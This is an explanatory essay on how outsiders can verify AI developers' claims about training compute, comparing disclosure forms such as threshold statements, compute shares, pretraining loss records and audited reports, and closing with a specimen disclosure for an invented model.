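Finding more efficient methods can take little compute. Barnett asked which of the 36 techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 could have been developed under strict compute limits. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, or with only eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation to test, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. These figures omit most failed attempts, and confirming that a technique works at full scale can take far more compute than inventing it. But a cap on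 the final training run alone would have prevented very few of the 36 techniques.

Post-training can also improve a model's abilities a great deal relative to the compute it uses. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind report in a joint post that R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Developers can then improve the finished product without further training if they give the model tools. Claude Code, for example, programs better than its underlying Claude model would alone because it can use outside software and data.

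A low total also leaves out most of a developer's research. Denain and Wu compared what three companies spent on final training runs with what they spent on all research compute:

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

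At these shares, a company that cut its final runs to one fifth and changed nothing else would reduce its spending on research compute by only 8 to 18%. If it spent the savings on experiments, the total would not fall. The shares are rough, particularly MiniMax's, which depends heavily on a guess about one video model. They are also shares of spending, and chips tend to do less arithmetic per dollar in experiments than in final runs, so the final runs' share of FLOP is probably somewhat higher.

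The rest of the compute could go to many medium-sized runs. According to Lee, the largest data centre of December 2025 could complete more than 20 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. A month of these runs would take about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly as much as Grok 4, although none of them would be large by current standards. A medium-sized run could also benefit from a larger one that the public never sees. Meta, for example, trained its smaller Llama 4 models partly on the outputs of Behemoth.

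A rival could not rule out a large undisclosed run from outside estimates alone and would need inside access. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors check how a country's data centres account for their chips' time, but the inspectors would first have to locate the chips. Scher and Thiergart think even sites with about 5,000 chips might need monitoring, because a developer could link several of them. Most of the technical methods they discuss would take years to develop, though whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff could start sooner.

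A strong reply to all this is that developers would not pay for large runs if small ones worked as well. Large runs are expensive, and training costs are rising about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes experiments as a way to be sure of a method before committing a lot of compute to it. On that view, a developer that runs the experiments but never makes the large run gives up much of their benefit. In their joint post, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind criticize compute as a measure, but they also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that take the most compute.

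The threefold annual gain in efficiency gives a rough idea of how much a developer would give up by keeping its compute constant. A year of better methods would be worth a threefold increase in compute, while a competitor that also followed the fivefold trend would gain the equivalent of a fifteenfold increase. This calculation assumes that the gains from better methods and more compute multiply, and Grok 4 is a reason to doubt that. Transformer reports that xAI trained it on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

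A series of totals is also much stronger evidence than one. If a developer claimed to keep its compute constant but secretly followed the trend, its true total would be 25 times what it claimed after two years and 125 times after three. An accurate estimate with a range of a factor of 10 would give odds against the claim of only 1.9 to 1 after one year, but 14 to 1 after two and about 380 to 1 after three. The 380 is probably too high, because very large errors are more common in real estimates than a normal distribution allows, but even a poor estimate could expose a false claim that continued for three years.

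However, a developer could end several years of restraint with one large training run. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that companies had kept building data centres while training runs grew more slowly, and warned that growth "could come back with a vengeance".

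## Choosing what to publish so that outsiders can check it

Outside estimates do not settle most claims about training compute, but developers can change that by publishing information that others can test. Developers used three forms of disclosure in late 2026. Anthropic published shares of its compute in September and a threshold statement in December, and both OpenAI and Anthropic published records of pretraining loss.

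### Comparing the forms of disclosure

The table compares those three forms with a rounded total and with a full set of components: parameters, training tokens, chip type, chip-hours, dates, utilisation and scope.

| What the developer publishes | What outsiders learn | Cost to the developer | How outsiders can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold statement | Which side of a limit the model falls on | Very low | Only an estimate wholly on the other side refutes it |
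| Rounded total | Roughly how much compute training took | Low | By comparison with outside estimates, which are often too wide |
| Full set of components | The total and how the developer calculated it | Highest | Two calculations that should agree |
| Shares of compute by purpose | How the developer divides its compute | Low to moderate | Hardly at all without an auditor |
| Pretraining loss | How well the model predicts text | Moderate | Only with access to the model and the test text |

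Rounding a total to one significant digit loses little information. A figure of 4 × 10^25 FLOP covers anything from 3.5 to 4.5 × 10^25. Even Epoch AI's most confident estimates cover a ninefold range. Rounding could hide a small increase from one model to the next, but not a fivefold one.

A threshold statement is more useful if it names the model and gives both a lower and an upper bound. McCandlish's statement about most of Anthropic's 2026 models did neither. A range such as "between 3 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP" would give competitors only a little more information and would be more precise than almost any outside estimate of a closed model.

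A full set of components is the easiest to test because it supports both an operation count and a hardware calculation. A developer could still falsify all the numbers consistently, as the Llama 3.1 example showed, but dates and chip counts make this harder. To halve its chip-hours on paper, a developer would have to claim fewer chips or a shorter run, and suppliers, staff or satellite images might contradict it. Publishing the full set also disadvantages the developer most, because the active parameters and token count show how it balanced model size against the amount of data, which it may have needed many experiments to work out.

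### Shares without a total

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published measurements of how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The allocation figures cover only the week of 13 to 20 July, when safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute and research led by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The two shares may overlap, since AI agents can do safety research, so they should not be added together.

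Anthropic says it chose to report on compute partly because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The number of chips is verifiable because chips leave a trail of contracts and power bills, but these shares describe how the chips are used, which is harder to verify.

A share gives an amount only when the reader knows what it is a share of:

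compute for one purpose = share × total research compute

Anthropic did not publish the total. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% range). If two-thirds of that capacity went to research, 6% of the research share would be equivalent to 34,000 to 69,000 H100s. The July figure was probably higher, because Anthropic had added a lot of capacity by then.

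Outsiders could do more with the same percentages from OpenAI, because it has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres, which they can use to estimate how many chips it has. But the total also depends on which chips are counted. Cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, and Epoch AI estimates that including the chips used for this would raise each developer's total by about 25%.

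Neither of Anthropic's categories separates out final training runs. If Anthropic published an exact figure for its research compute, outsiders would therefore know how much compute it used for safety, but not how much it used to train any version of Claude.

### Loss records

Pretraining loss is a measure of how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The developer gives the pretrained model some text, notes the probability that the model assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithms:

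loss = −(1/N) × [ln(p₁) + ln(p₂) + … + ln(p_N)]

Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model assigns to one of them. A lower loss is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero. The loss is also called log-perplexity.

On 22 November, Pachocki published OpenAI's losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The table gives some of these losses, taken from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each implies for the correct token.

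| Model or milestone | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

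Two days later, METR researchers analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fitting two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast.

Outsiders cannot tell from the losses how much of this came from extra compute and how much from better methods. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues for a fairly ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the research accumulated in that time to much larger runs. gw cites a remark by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, brought together two years of research. The five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2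 Astra would also have left time for another large run, which outsiders usually expect to take three or four months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but criticises METR's analysis for leaving out this possibility.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham also discuss what additional data would help to interpret the acceleration. The most useful addition for separating compute from methods would be the one Raschka asks for, which is the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. Suppose that, with unchanged methods, loss fell by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in compute. A fall from 0.90 to 0.80 could then mean:

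- 100 times as much compute and no better methods;
- 10 times as much compute and methods worth another factor of 10;
- the same compute and methods worth a factor of 100.

If the developer published totals showing a tenfold increase, outsiders could rule out the first and third explanations.

Large gains at constant compute are possible. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data made training 12 times as efficient, and six years of better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient. These runs used one ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run, so the exact factors may not apply to frontier models.

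Patel and Han could not compare their models by loss because they varied the training data, and a model predicts text better if it has trained on similar text. OpenAI's record has the same weakness to a lesser degree. The test text comes from OpenAI's own code, so putting more code into the training data could lower the loss without any extra compute.

Loss per token also depends on how a developer divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the tokeniser it introduced with GPT-4o. If a new tokeniser produced 10% fewer tokens from the same text, the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to 1.01, because each token would contain more text to predict. Developers can avoid this problem by reporting loss per character. Comparing OpenAI's losses with the record that Anthropic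 published on 4 December is harder still, since Anthropic presumably did not test its models on OpenAI's private code.

Loss also doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz points out that, by this measure, GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released almost three years earlier. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 have about the same loss but score 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Lorica also reports Anthropic's worries that limiting pretraining would give developers a reason to push reinforcement learning further, and that they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

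The acceleration in loss may not mean that models' overall abilities are improving faster, since two capability indices do not show the same break in trend. METR suggests that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual research.

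Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits it had little held-out text. Mowshowitz doubts that Ord is right, but outsiders can't settle the matter because they would need OpenAI's pretrained models and test text to repeat the measurements.

### The case for publishing totals

Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler argue in Our World in Data that companies should have to publish the training compute of their models. Their main reason is that compute and methods face different limits. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and new power plants and grid connections take years to build. These constraints could slow progress if it has recently come mostly from using more compute, but if it has come mostly from better methods, it could continue quickly and leave governments little time to react.

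They compare this with the Industrial Revolution. People living through it could see output rising, but to judge how far output would rise, they needed to know whether people were working longer hours or using better machines. Working hours are much more limited than improvements to machines.

They add that developers already have the figures and could publish them immediately, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for openness. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI wanted to "be extremely transparent".

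One objection to publishing compute totals is that they would help competitors. This objection has become a little stronger since OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' losses, because a competitor could compare a model's compute with its loss as well as its test scores. A developer could publish its totals a year late, but a rival checking a current promise of restraint needs them sooner. A rule covering every large developer would be better, because each would learn about the others and none would lose out by going first.

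Another objection is that developers count compute differently. Developers can resolve most of this problem by publishing what the total covers alongside the total itself, because a reader who knows how much compute went into post-training and synthetic data can add or subtract it.

Critics also say that compute is the wrong quantity to track. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for a limit than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. This is a fair criticism of a limit based only on compute, but a weaker argument against publishing totals, because outsiders can't measure efficiency without knowing how much compute a developer used.

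The criticism is stronger for a rival trying to judge restraint, because the rival also needs to know how much compute goes to research as a whole.

### Audited reports of compute allocation

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers. Independent auditors would check the reports (Lifland, 2026, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*). Lifland wants AI companies to slow down and sees these reports as the first step, because they would let a company prove that it had cut back.

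Lifland thinks limiting research compute would slow progress more effectively than delaying training runs. If developers delayed the runs but continued their research, they would accumulate better methods and could make sudden progress once training resumed. Others could also steal or copy those methods in the meantime.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe what a report would contain and how a company would prepare it:

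1. The company logs all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.
2. It converts the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents.
3. It uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs by whether they help to make its models more capable, and estimates how much compute was idle.
4. It publishes the resulting shares, for example every two weeks.
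5. An independent auditor verifies them.

Their example report has these categories:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results feeding back into capabilities | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The report would also explain the method, give the chip-conversion ratios and an estimated error rate, and list any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the company had classified as not improving capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Readers could then judge whether the company's classification was reasonable.

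Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. Anthropic may define safety work differently, so its 6% is not directly comparable to the 4% for other research in this example. Anthropic's figure is also a share of research compute, whereas the 4% is a share of all compute.

In a second example, a company that is slowing down spends 20% of its compute on capabilities, compared with 66% before (the 64% and 2% in the table). That share has fallen by more than two-thirds, but if the company's total compute grew fourfold in the meantime, its capabilities compute would have risen by about a fifth, because 20% of the new total equals 80% of the old one. Both examples give only percentages. A published report that also gave total H100-equivalent hours would be much more useful to a rival.

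The categories combine final training runs with experiments, so the report would not reveal any one model's training compute and could only supplement a published total.

### What auditors can add

According to Lifland, an auditor must establish that the compute it can see is being used as the company says, and that the company has no other compute. Outsiders can do very little to check either. An auditor with access to the company's records could compare its chip logs with its rental contracts, invoices and electricity use, and ask the company to explain any difference.

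Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they believe stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If the error is 6% of all compute, that share of the chips Anthropic is estimated to have had in December 2025 could have performed about 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, twice the threshold in McCandlish's statement. An audit this accurate could show that a company had cut its research deeply, but it could not rule out one undeclared frontier training run by a large developer.

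Anthropic has said that evaluators from several outside organisations will have access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams and will monitor metrics including compute allocation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators. Amodei also proposed auditing and embedded evaluators as two of five principles for legislation, so that other developers would have to accept them too.

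METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence so far of what this kind of access can achieve. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Outsiders could not have ruled out that explanation, because they have no training compute figures for Anthropic's recent models.

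Outsiders also can't check evidence that a developer removes from an assessor's report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings relied on the redacted material.

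Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement on questions where the evidence allows several answers. Its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the redactions cover METR's analysis of several bottlenecks that might slow progress and details of what besides AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

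The amount of compute behind the acceleration is also in dispute. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share is below half, because Anthropic would have had good reason to expand its research compute as AI made its researchers more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which:

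rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

On this model, quadrupling research compute would raise the rate by a factor of 1.9, even with no extra labour. Anthropic's filing shows that its total compute spending almost quadrupled in a year, but outsiders don't know how fast its research compute grew. They can't work this out from METR's statement about training compute, because experiments use compute too.

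Companies can also change their minds about what they need to keep secret. Mowshowitz quotes Nathan Calvin, who had no inside information but suspected that the full METR report included Anthropic's pretraining losses. Anthropic published its loss record a month after METR's report. If Calvin was right, Anthropic decided within that month that it could release some of the evidence it had removed from the published version.

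Auditing a published total would avoid much of this difficulty. The auditor would only need to confirm that the figure was accurate to within, say, 10% for the stated scope. The evidence could stay confidential, and the public would still have a specific number to compare with other information.

### Where to publish

Developers have more reason to be accurate when false statements carry penalties. Dean and Larsen suggest starting with California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under their proposal, a company would include its compute report in that framework.

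SB 53 would give fairly weak protection against false compute figures. The law limits penalties to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that spends billions of dollars on compute each quarter. Its ban on false statements covers statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the company's own framework, and a company could argue that a compute figure concerns neither. The protection would be stronger if the framework committed the company to accurate reporting.

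Dean and Larsen want the reports moved as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or direct regulation. They expect this to improve accuracy even if nobody sues, because chief executives and boards would want to check the figures internally before signing them.

A share registration statement, such as Anthropic's, carries especially strong liability, but a company files one only when it registers securities for sale. Compute figures for later models would go into quarterly and annual reports, which senior executives must certify. Investors suing over a false statement in those reports generally face the same burden of proof as with a blog post. They must also show that the false statement cost them money, and an understated training total might never affect the share price. Securities law protects investors, but a false claim of restraint might do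 the most harm to rivals and the public.

Direct regulation fits the purpose better. Developers of models above 10^25 FLOP must already notify the European Commission, which can fine them under the AI Act for supplying incorrect information. A developer could publish the same total it gives the Commission with little extra work. Anyone who doubted the published figure could ask the Commission whether it matched the one submitted, although confidentiality rules might prevent an answer.

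Penalties deter false statements only if someone is likely to discover them, so filings that carry penalties still need an audit. The audit works best if the auditor checks the figures before the company files them.

### A specimen disclosure

The example below is for an invented model. Its pretraining compute is 6 × 100 billion parameters × 60 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The chip-hours and utilisation give the same result. Adding the compute for the private synthetic data gives the total under the European rules, 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

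A developer that considers its parameter and token counts too sensitive to publish could show them only to the auditor. Outsiders could not then do the operation count, but they could still do the hardware calculation and compare the chips and dates with other evidence. The line for all research compute gives the denominator that Anthropic's shares lacked, and lets a rival see whether research as a whole is growing.

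| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, within 10%: 3.6 × 10^25 for pretraining and 0.9 × 10^25 for post-training |
| Scope | Excludes recomputation, evaluations, experiments and failed runs; generating private synthetic data took a further 0.2 × 10^25 FLOP; no teacher model |
| Parameters | 2 trillion, of which 100 billion active |
| Pretraining tokens | 60 trillion, including repeated passes |
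| Chips | 20,000 Nvidia H100s, using 16-bit arithmetic |
| Dates | Pretraining from 1 March to 22 April 2026; post-training from 27 April to 31 May 2026 |
| Chip-hours and utilisation | Pretraining: 25.4 million at 40%; post-training: 16.8 million at 15% |
| Pretraining loss | 0.80 per token, on a test text that only the auditor holds |
| All research compute, January to June 2026 | 530 million H100-equivalent hours, of which this model took 8% |
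| Audit and filing | An independent auditor compared the chip logs with suppliers' invoices; the developer filed the same figures with its regulator |
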